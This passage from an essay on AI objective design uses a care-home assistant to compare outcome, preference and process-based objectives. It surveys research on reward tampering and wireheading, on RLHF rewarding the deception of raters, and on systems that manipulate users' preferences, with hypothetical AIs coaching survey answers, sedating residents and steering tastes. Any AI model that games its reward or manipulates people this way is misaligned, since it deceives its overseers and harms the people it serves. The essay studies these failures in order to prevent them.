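*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the claim that omissions cause the trouble. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. The person's utility U(*s*) rises whenever any attribute of the state *s* rises and the rest stay the same. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Every attribute has a lowest possible value. The system maximizes its own objective.

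Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the resources to increase something it scores. This may be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad, but the second theorem gives a condition under which the system eventually takes the person below any given level of utility, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The necessary and sufficient condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any standard the person might set. (Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with U(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.) This holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for its cost as it increases.

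Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system and four attributes, but two attributes are enough to show it. Suppose a resident's wellbeing is her comfort plus her company, and the home's resources limit her to combinations in which comfort² + company² is at most 100. The owner scores the assistant on comfort alone.

| Comfort (scored) | Company (not scored) | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
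| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The score rises on every line. Her wellbeing also rises at first, peaks at about 14.1 when comfort and company are both 7.07, and then falls below its starting level. She loses 2.8 points of company for the last 0.4 points of comfort. No resident would want that trade, but the assistant always accepts it because its score doesn't count company. An owner who checked after the first improvement would have seen both numbers going up. Her wellbeing stops falling at 10.0 only because company cannot go below zero here. If the score omitted a good that could fall much further, such as freedom from pain, the total could drop much more.

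This result is compatible with scoring only outcomes, because the person's true utility depends on the state of the world and not on how it came about. If the owner scored comfort and company together, the assistant would stop at 7.07 of each, the best combination the home allows. In this model, a complete outcome-only objective is safe, and better optimisation only makes it more useful.

For owners who cannot write a complete objective, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could hold everything outside its objective constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But it would have to know what not to disturb, and in the table this rule would block every improvement, because any gain in comfort reduces company. Or the owner could keep revising the objective to target whatever currently adds most to wellbeing for the resources it uses. With comfort at 2.8 and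 company at 9.6, a unit of resources put into comfort adds more than three times as much wellbeing as one put into company, so the owner should target comfort. At 7.07 each, both add the same amount, and the process should stop. This method is guaranteed to work only if the system wastes nothing it takes from the omitted goods and changes the world slowly compared with how often the owner checks.

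The model's one generous assumption is that the comfort score is the resident's actual comfort and the assistant cannot tamper with it. So the theorems explain why an assistant scored on falls and infections would lock the front door, but not why one would coach residents on their survey answers.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

AI researchers have a separate proposal for tampering. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, an agent receives a number called a reward and learns to get as much of it as possible. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that earns 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win. A sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensor so that it always reports 1. Everitt and Hutter compare this agent with one that values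 the position on the board:

Reward agent: V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) B(*r* | *s*) *r*

Utility agent: V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) *u*(*s*)

Here V(*a*) is the value of an action, B(*s* | *a*) is the agent's estimate of the probability that the action leads to state *s*, and B(*r* | *s*) is its estimate of the probability of receiving reward *r* in that state. The reward does not appear in the second formula, so the utility agent gains nothing by faking it.

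But no agent has direct access to the world, so *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) defines utility over the model of the world that the agent has learned. Hibbard shows in small examples that such an agent would choose not to tamper with its observations. In one, the agent can see a switch and earns a point whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. The switch holds its position for a while and then resets at random, so an agent that watches it is certain of three predictions in every four and guesses the other, averaging 0.875 points per prediction. The agent could instead feed itself any observations it liked, but it would then lose track of the switch and average 0.5. Hibbard's argument depends on the world being partly unpredictable, since an agent that could predict everything would have no need to observe it. It also depends on the model being right, since,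 as he notes, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

Everitt and Hutter add that an objective must refer to the right part of the state of the world. They divide each state into an inner state, such as the chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensors. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has nothing to gain from deceiving itself. But if its utility function is defined over the whole state and rewards a high sensor reading, it will deceive itself as readily as any reward agent.

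Nobody knows how to write such a function for something as vague as happiness, so Everitt and Hutter also consider agents that learn what to value from the rewards people give them. These agents can cheat by tampering with the evidence they learn from. Suppose a chess agent assigns a two-thirds probability to the theory that losing is worth −1 and one-third to the mistaken theory that losing is worth 1, while a neutral result is worth 0 on both. It can lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. The evidence then supports the mistaken theory, and the agent counts the loss as a success worth 1. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions after which the agent expects the rewards that its current beliefs about value would predict. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral result. In a toy simulation with 20 states, a reward-maximizing agent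 always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum. The restricted agent could usually choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that goes into it, and gives design principles that remove the incentive for both. This line of research offers an answer to coached surveys in the care home. An assistant that values what residents feel, according to its own best model, would predict that coaching a resident doesn't change how she feels.

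### When the state to be scored is a mind

Sedation, unlike coaching, changes how residents feel, and an accurate model would register the change. If the owner scored true mood instead of survey answers, coaching would drop back to 5.0, but sedation could stay at 8.5. Everitt and Hutter note that a reward agent would enter Nozick's experience machine and a utility agent would not. But a utility agent whose goal is other people's pleasure has good reason to put those people in the machine.

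Bill Hibbard's own work shows how hard this is to see. In his column *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed building machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using human happiness to reward more intelligent machines. He foresaw one degenerate solution, in which a machine rewarded for average happiness could learn to kill unhappy people. In his slide *What is This Thing Called Love?*, he therefore specified that the reward should not be a single average, and compared the machine to a mother who values every child.

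In an exchange he later recounted in an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it. This is a fair answer to the objection as Yudkowsky put it, which concerns a recogniser that mistakes a picture for a face. It does not address a machine that makes people happy by drugging them, because even a perfect recogniser would correctly identify them as happy.

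By 2015 Hibbard was treating this as a separate problem, which he called "corrupting the reward generator". Human happiness generates the reward, so the machine can get more reward by changing the humans. He identified this with what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. His solution is a utility function that judges the world at one time by the values of people at another. An assistant built this way would judge an afternoon under sedation next month by what the residents care about today, before it has done anything to them. Hibbard similarly explains why a man refuses an addictive drug. The man may know that he would want the drug once addicted, but he decides based on his present concern for his health, family and work.

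Making people's present values part of the objective blocks sedation without a rule against sedatives, but those values can also be mistaken. A resident who dreads moving to a sunnier room may be glad of the move within a week.

Everitt and Hutter's theorem also requires the world to be separate from the instrument that measures it. In chess, the board is separate from the camera. But a resident's mind is both the thing that should go well and the source of the measurement. If the staff teach her to expect less and she then feels satisfied, whether they have improved her inner state or distorted the instrument depends on what wellbeing is. Hedonists would say that her state has improved, and some of them accept wireheading for the same reason.

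### Indices with several parts

A psychologist might say that the mistake was to score mood at all. The best-known richer measure is PERMA, which divides wellbeing into positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Engagement means being absorbed in what one is doing, not clicks or viewing time. Aliman and Kester checked PERMA against a list of imagined disasters and judged that it would rule out permanent grins, electrodes in the pleasure centres and forced lobotomies, because people in those conditions would be unlikely to meet all five criteria.

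Some invented numbers show why it helps. Suppose the residents average 5 out of 10 on each of the five parts. Sedation raises positive emotions to 9 but lowers the other four parts to 2, so the overall mean falls to 3.4. Better care that adds half a point to every part raises the mean to 5.5. Sedation goes from the best option to one of the worst. If the index comes from a questionnaire, though, coaching is no harder than before, because the staff have five answers to coach instead of one.

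A richer index does not settle whose wellbeing to count, so the secret genocide that Aliman and Kester describe, whose few survivors all flourish, still scores well. This loophole looks repairable. The owner could score everyone who lived in the home at the start of the year, wherever they live by the end of it, and give the dead a zero. Moving out the twenty unhappiest residents would then not raise the score, and letting them die would lower the original mean from 5.0 to 4.6. (This arithmetic changes if the scale allows lives to score below zero, as some QALY value sets do.) These cases are evidence of careless counting more than of a flaw in every measure of results.

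Aliman and Kester instead argue that the designers have left out how people alive today react to the prospect of such a future. They propose to score the whole transition, from the starting state through the action to the outcome, and cite research which found that people value how others treat them independently of what they get. They deny that they are consequentialising older moral theories, but their proposal again scores histories. The difference is that the weights would come from people's reactions to simulated futures, perhaps in virtual reality. An optimiser that can lower people's expectations could presumably shape those reactions too.

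A harder problem for any index is knowing when its list is complete. PERMA has no entry for privacy, or for being told the truth about one's brother. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) repeats an example of Yudkowsky's in which a single happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. Most people find this repulsive because it lacks variety and growth, but few would have thought to list either beforehand. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem implies that a strong optimiser would drive any good missing from the list to its minimum.

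In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat an objective as a message about what the designer wants and measure its content in bits. They prove that, in a broad class of complex environments, a fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the message is impractically long. Outcomes in their model can be entire histories of observations, so scoring histories instead of final states does not by itself avoid the problem. The result holds whether programmers write the objective by hand or a system learns it from human choices. Incompetent agents are harmless in these environments because an untrained robot just falls over, whereas a superintelligent one pursuing an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world.

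This result supports both camps. The objective fails because it lacks information, as defenders of outcome scoring have said all along. But if nobody can supply that information for a very capable system, its designer cannot follow the advice to "score whatever you left out". Much weaker optimisers, such as the managers of a care home, may do little harm with an incomplete list of outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues show that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still produce valuable results. They contrast objectives that score outcomes with ones that evaluate the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate what people do. However, a system that learns this way may never find a treatment that no doctor has thought of.

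## The view that people's own preferences should be the target

The main appeal of making people's own preferences the target is that the care home's owner would not need a complete list of what matters in a life if the residents could supply it. Most residents do not want to spend their days sedated, so sedation scores badly even though it makes them feel calm. They want their afternoon walk and the truth about their relatives, so the assistant has a reason to respect both, although nobody wrote either into the objective. A preference target also counts things people care about other than how they feel. If a resident wants her daughter to recover from an illness, a drug that stops her worrying does not satisfy that preference.

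*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) explains another reason economists favour preferences. By relying on what people choose or would pay for, economists avoid deciding what a good life is, which protects people who disagree about it.

### Four kinds of preference

People who think preferences should be the target mean different things by "preference," and the degenerate solutions they exclude depend on which meaning they use.

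| Kind of preference | How the assistant finds it | What it excludes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | From what the resident chooses | Coaching her survey answers, which no longer count | Making her dependent on a sedative so that she asks for it |
| Stated | From what she says she wants | Supplying the sedative when she says she wants to give it up | Coaching |
| Informed | By working out what she would want if she knew the facts | A sedative she accepts because staff call it a vitamin | Lowered expectations, if she knows the facts but has stopped hoping |
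| Idealised | By working out what she would want after full, unbiased reflection | In principle, all of these | Any mistake about what she would conclude |

Revealed preferences look the most objective, but behaviour is ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that AI researchers most often use, in which the probability of a choice *c* rises with its expected utility U(*c*):

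P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[U(*c*)])

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. Suppose a resident can watch television or go for a walk each afternoon, and she chooses television 95 times out of 100. If β is 1, she values television about 3 points more than walking. If β is 3, the gap is only about 1 point. If β is −1, she values walking about 3 points more but usually chooses television anyway. All three readings fit her behaviour equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd readings like the last one. The assistant therefore needs assumptions about how people make mistakes before it can learn anything from their choices.

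Idealised preferences exclude the most, but nobody can observe them. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* argues that highly idealised preferences cannot in practice guide a planner, and that stricter conditions on which desires count may encourage policies that override people's actual desires.

None of the four kinds determines how to combine different people's preferences. If moving out the twenty unhappiest residents would give each of the other eighty 0.2 points and take 0.7 from each of the twenty, the gains would total 16 points and the losses 14. An assistant that maximises the total would move the twenty out against their will.

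### Machines that do not know what people want

Whichever kind of preference the owner picks, the assistant has to learn what the residents prefer. AI assistants are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's responses and the system learns to produce the kind they favour. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that RLHF can reward deception, because a system can fool the people who rate it.

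Assistance games are meant to remove that reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define one as a game in which a human and a robot share a single payoff:

R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching her. The robot's payoff is her actual reward, not her opinion of its work, so it gains nothing by misleading her.

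In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then infer that she strongly preferred paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can infer that she has little preference either way and make 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that ignoring the robot is not, in general, the human's best policy, because she does better by teaching it what she values.

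A care-home assistant designed to follow residents' own preferences would treat survey answers as evidence of what they want, so it would have no reason to coach residents on how to answer. It would also have a reason to ask before giving anyone a sedative.

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 arrangements of blocks. Each correct block added or removed earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. In simulations, a model of a human player working alone completed 71% of the house in 200 actions. With the assistant, the two together completed 80%, and the simulated player took only 158 actions. If the assistant built the walls too high and the player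 knocked out one block, the assistant removed the rest of the extra row. Real players rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

An assistant's actions can change people's preferences, but not the plan for a Minecraft house. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ, the parameters of the human's reward function, as "static". Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that assistance games need a true utility function that the machine can identify, and cite arguments that human goals keep changing and cannot be determined precisely.

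### Television and music lessons

Suppose a resident values an afternoon walk at 10 and an afternoon of television at 2. The assistant can recommend gripping programmes and make discouraging remarks about the weather until she values walking at 1 and television at 12.

If the owner scores the assistant on her final preferences, it steers her, because steering scores 12 and letting her walk scores 10. She ends up with what she wants most, so every check on her satisfaction comes back positive. If the owner scores it on her initial preferences, steering scores only 2, so the assistant lets her walk.

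Initial preferences seem to be the wrong target when she could come to enjoy something new. She values an afternoon of music at 1 today, but would value it at 12 after a year of lessons. An assistant scored on her initial preferences compares 1 with 10 and refuses to teach her, as it would refuse anything else she has yet to learn to love.

A compromise would be to count both. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a case against freezing people's preferences and cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should give weight to her past, present and future values. Suppose the owner gives her final preferences a weight of *w* and her initial ones 1 − *w*:

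Television after steering: 2(1 − *w*) + 12*w* = 2 + 10*w*

Music after lessons: 1(1 − *w*) + 12*w* = 1 + 11*w*

Walking, with no change in her preferences, scores 10 at any weight. Television beats it when *w* is above 0.80, and music beats it when *w* is above about 0.82. Any weight that allows the music lessons therefore also allows steering her toward television, and a weight of 0.81 allows only the steering. Most people would welcome the lessons and object to the steering, but the scores don't reflect their reason for doing so.

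### Eight objectives for a person who changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Its model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state θ to the state of the world. θ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions affect how it changes. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can get different scores under different θ. If no course of action is best under every θ the person could reach, the case is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to choose which reward functions to evaluate by.

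In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories, and he currently scores seeing one at −100. But seeing one would turn him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, so converting him produces a net gain if the system plans at least three steps ahead. They note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, as the music lessons do.

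They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Making her easier to please raises the score |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to everything before it | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | It can lock in her present preferences and make her later self miserable |
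| Natural shifts reward | Hers as they would have developed without the system | The system cannot help her improve on that course, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | The system can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers at the next step only | Quick tricks still pay, and the system is less capable |
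| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every cognitive state she could reach | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

By their account, recommender systems trained on users' running reactions come closest to real-time reward, and standard RLHF to final reward.

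A system that optimizes initial reward can change a person's preferences even though it ignores all later ones. Carroll and colleagues show this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he scores each further period at −10.

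Shortening the system's planning horizon does not reliably help either. Suppose it takes 30 days to steer the resident towards television, and she still values it at only 2 during that time. Steering loses 8 points a day, or 240 points in total, and then gains 2 points a day, so it raises the total reward only if the system looks more than 150 days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which a person can change once and never change back. Given a long enough horizon, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change if the long-run average reward is higher after it than it could be without it. But clickbait raises reward immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system uses it and a far-sighted one may not.

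ParetoUD is their own proposal and the most cautious of the eight. It accepts a policy π only if every reachable version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no other passing policy would make one version of the resident better off without making another worse off. This blocks the steering, because her present self would be worse off. It also blocks the music lessons if she would otherwise spend the time walking. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

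These examples are small and invented, and they assume that the designer knows exactly how preferences will change. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Because the designer already has full knowledge, knowing the person better would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues remain "cautiously optimistic" because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgment counts.

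### Preferences that have shrunk to fit

Preferences also adapt when nobody is trying to change them. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983, reissued 2016) uses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Elster asks why people's wants should settle a choice if the lack of that choice has already shaped those wants.

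Teaching the care home's residents to expect less would raise a score based on satisfied preferences, just as it raises a happiness score. The preference view therefore rules out sedating residents more easily than it rules out lowering their expectations.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, compares several accounts of what is wrong with such preferences. Elster objects to the process, an unconscious adjustment that relieves the pain of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen objects to what it does to measurement, because a person who is hungry, homeless and ill can still score well if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks at what people have stopped wanting. For her, a preference is adaptive if it rejects something on her list of basic capabilities because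 of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unthinking habit. (Sen and Nussbaum conclude that a person's real opportunities are a better target.)

These accounts can disagree about the same person. A man who has lost the use of his legs and deliberately takes up chess has adapted to his circumstances, but this need not involve Elster's unconscious process or Nussbaum's injustice. If a woman grew up being told that girls do not need schooling and never wanted any, her preference fits Nussbaum's account but may not fit Elster's, because she had no earlier ambition to give up.

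Robeyns thinks adaptation is real but warns against seeing it everywhere. A study of British people born in 1970 found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to stay in full-time education at sixteen when they had the option. Deprivation may have shrunk their ambitions, but some may have wanted to stay and decided that their families needed the money. Robeyns describes a similar warning from the philosopher Serene Khader that observers can mistake an outside constraint for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A review in development studies found only limited evidence for adaptation.

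The main reply to Sen and Nussbaum is that discounting people's preferences invites paternalism. If the care home's staff may set aside a preference as adaptive, they can set aside any preference they find inconvenient. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal should distinguish the good ones from the bad. On this view, staff should ask the man who has settled for a chair by the window whether he is content to have become someone who wants that. Under Khader's remedy, too, a development worker who suspects that people's preferences have adapted first discusses with them how those preferences affect their lives, then works out any changes with them.

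### Preferences about how preferences may change

Bruckner's test relies on higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Higher-order preferences can separate the two cases that no weighting could. The resident might say beforehand that she would like to become someone who loves music and would hate to become someone who prefers television to walking. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such preferences only indirectly, because its reward functions score events, not changes from one reward function to another.

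Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to use higher-order preferences, which they call meta-preferences, as constraints. Their system tries to improve a person's wellbeing as best it can estimate it, but may use only policies that respect five limits:

- Inner coherence: the system must not put her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values into lasting conflict with one another.
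- Reflective endorsement: she must not regret the course of events when she looks back from the end.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the system must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her future options open.

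Bounded influence has the most developed formula. At each time *t*, the system compares her expected preferences under its own policy π with those under the baseline π₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here *d* measures distance. Δ(*t*) must stay below one limit at every step, and its sum over time must stay below a second limit.

The resident's case shows how much the constraints depend on one another. Reflective endorsement would not stop the steering, because by the end she values television at 12 and is glad of the change. A limit on the size of the change would not help much either, because the steering moves her valuation of television by 10 points and of walking by 9, while the lessons move her valuation of music by 11. Epistemic integrity would block the steering if the remarks about the weather were false, but not if the assistant mentioned every shower and never the sunshine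 while she still had an accurate idea of how often it rains.

Whether an influence is acceptable therefore depends largely on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for education might be what a human tutor would do. Compared with a good music teacher, the lessons add hardly any influence, so they pass. But whoever chose that baseline had already decided that teaching music is legitimate and pushing television is not. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, calling their list one possible set of constraints and leaving the distances, limits and baselines for others to settle. They add that a baseline of non-intervention is wrong where people's preferences are already heading towards harm, as in addiction.

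Designers also set constraints of this kind, and they may misjudge what a particular person would accept. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) would leave more of the choice to the user. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, they want AI companies to offer an opt-in mode that aims at long-term results such as less regret and progress towards the user's goals. Users would decide whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. To avoid paternalism, the assistant would state its objectives, justify any disagreement and let users overrule it.

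Letting people overrule an assistant settles some conflicts but makes it harder for them to commit themselves in advance. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her earlier request achieves little if she can always overrule the assistant, but if she can't, the assistant is enforcing wishes she may no longer hold.

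Higher-order preferences can change too. An assistant that can make the resident love television might also make her glad that she loves it. Recording her higher-order preferences before the assistant starts work would avoid this, but she might later have good reasons to revise them, which is the same problem that initial preferences have. Many people also have no settled view about how they want to change. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to help users work out what they value through conversation. That should produce more considered answers than a quick survey, but the model then helps to form the preferences it is meant to discover.

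### Goals other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant that helps someone over a long period should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy the person's preferences. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so when preferences conflict or change, more data about preferences cannot show which ones to follow. A good assistant would not assume that it knows what the person wants. If the person faced a hard choice, such as between two careers, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It would let the person's values grow without manipulating them, and it would refuse to help the person harm others.

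They argue that developers already do something like this. The people who rate responses in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and true, rather than say what they want for themselves. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) similarly favors the values people aspire to over the preferences they reveal, and argues that AI systems should be competent, honest, lawful and "concerned with outcomes rather than approval".

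Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, with different standards for different kinds of system. Negotiating every decision would be too slow, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems use faster methods to approximate what people would agree to.

Critics can fairly say that this proposal still relies on the distinction the preference view could not draw, between legitimate changes in a person's values and manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer no formula for it, but their proposal lets designers draw on what people already know about good and bad helpers. A good music teacher tells her pupil what the lessons are for and stops if the pupil asks. The assistant that talks down the weather hides what it is doing, so the resident never gets the chance to refuse. An objective that scores only the resident's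 preferences, whether before or after they change, does not capture that difference.

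## The view that the way a result is reached should be scored

A process-based objective scores or restricts the steps taken, regardless of the result. For example, an observer can check at the time whether a music teacher is open with her pupil, without deciding whose preferences count or predicting what the pupil will enjoy next year.

Consent, honesty and sound clinical steps can all be checked in this way. An inspector can enforce a rule that residents may be sedated only with a medical reason and their agreement by checking the medicine cabinet and the files, without measuring happiness. In Newark, inspectors found failures of informed consent that the survival rate could not have shown.

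### Limits, scores and fair treatment

People who want the process to count mean at least three different things. One is Nozick's 1974 idea that people's rights are "side constraints", fixed limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. A side constraint against deception forbids the care-home assistant to lie even when lying would prevent two other lies. An optimiser with side constraints removes the forbidden options before comparing scores, so sedation's score of 8.5 would make no difference. Nozick left open whether a constraint may give way to prevent a catastrophe.

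Limits are vulnerable to Bostrom's objection that each new rule blocks one bad method and leaves the others open. For example, a ban on sedatives still allows sedating residents with alcohol. Requiring informed consent for anything that alters a resident's mood covers more methods, but somebody has to judge what counts as informed.

The physician Avedis Donabedian wanted to assess the steps of medical care. In 1966 he divided the quality of care into structure (staff, equipment and organisation), process (what doctors and patients do) and outcome (the effect on health). He regarded outcomes as the final test of care, but warned that they depend on much besides the care. Examining the process shows more directly whether doctors practised medicine properly. A hospital can score the process, for example by the percentage of patients who received a recommended treatment.

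The economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer argue that people value fair treatment in itself, and call this value procedural utility. Some of their evidence comes from Switzerland, where people report higher life satisfaction in cantons that give citizens more say over laws. The difference is smaller for foreign residents, who live under the same laws but cannot vote on them. Foreigners differ from citizens in other ways too, but this pattern suggests that people value taking part.

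Procedural utility is part of how well a person's life is going, so it fits easily into an outcome score. For the same reason, it gives weak protection against secret wrongs. If a resident never learns that a nurse drugged her tea, she has no sense of unfair treatment to report, but the rule about consent still protects her.

### Rewarding sound steps in mathematics

AI researchers have studied step scoring most closely in mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer. Outcome supervision trains a system on whether its answer is right, and process supervision trains it on the individual steps of its reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school problems. Models that imitated worked solutions got 22.3% of the answers wrong, and models that learned only from final answers got 23.5%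 wrong. But at least 12.4% of the correct answers from models trained directly on final answers had a mistake in the working, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These reasoning error rates are rough, because the human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained one model to judge steps and another to judge whole solutions by their final answers, then used each to choose the best of many attempts at a problem. The step judge estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Four steps at 95% and one at 20% give 0.95⁴ × 0.2, or about 16%, so a single doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. The solutions it chose were right for 78.2%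 of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome judge. Lightman and colleagues did not train the problem-solving model against either judge, so the results do not show how reliable a step judge remains when a system is trained to score well on it.

Outcome-only training has since done better than these results might suggest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model, as trained on outcomes alone. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a strong judge of steps as a by-product of training on outcomes. Step scoring remains in use, but *Scaling Large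 Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says its main difficulty is getting reliable labels without paying people to check everything. *VeriGate* (2026) tries to combine the two, because outcome rewards are hard to cheat "when the verifier is trustworthy", while step judges are learned models that can be biased and exploited.

That condition holds for arithmetic but not for a wellbeing survey, which has no answer key. The success of outcome-only training in mathematics therefore gives the owner of the care home little reason to expect the same success.

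Some step scores also bring the outcome back in. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* defines the reward for step *k* as

*r*_k = P(correct final answer | steps 1 to *k*)

If each step were scored by how likely it made a high survey score, instead of a correct answer, coaching a resident would earn nearly full marks. Step scoring protects residents only if the judge assesses whether the step itself is sound.

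### Removing the reason to change the user

A step that is harmless by itself can be objectionable as part of a plan. For example, recommending a gripping programme is fine, but recommending one every day in order to change what a resident wants is not. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the system's incentive to follow such a plan. In the simplest case, this requires a causal diagram with three nodes: the system's action A, the user's preferences Z and the reward R, such as clicks.

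A → R

A → Z → R

A recommendation can earn a click directly, because it suits the user's present taste. It can also change her taste so that later recommendations earn more clicks. The system can have an incentive to control her preferences only if a chain of arrows runs from A through Z to R. Designers cannot stop recommendations from affecting people, but they can leave that effect out of the reward:

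Ordinary objective: R(*a*, Z(*a*))

Path-specific objective: R(*a*, Z(*ā*))

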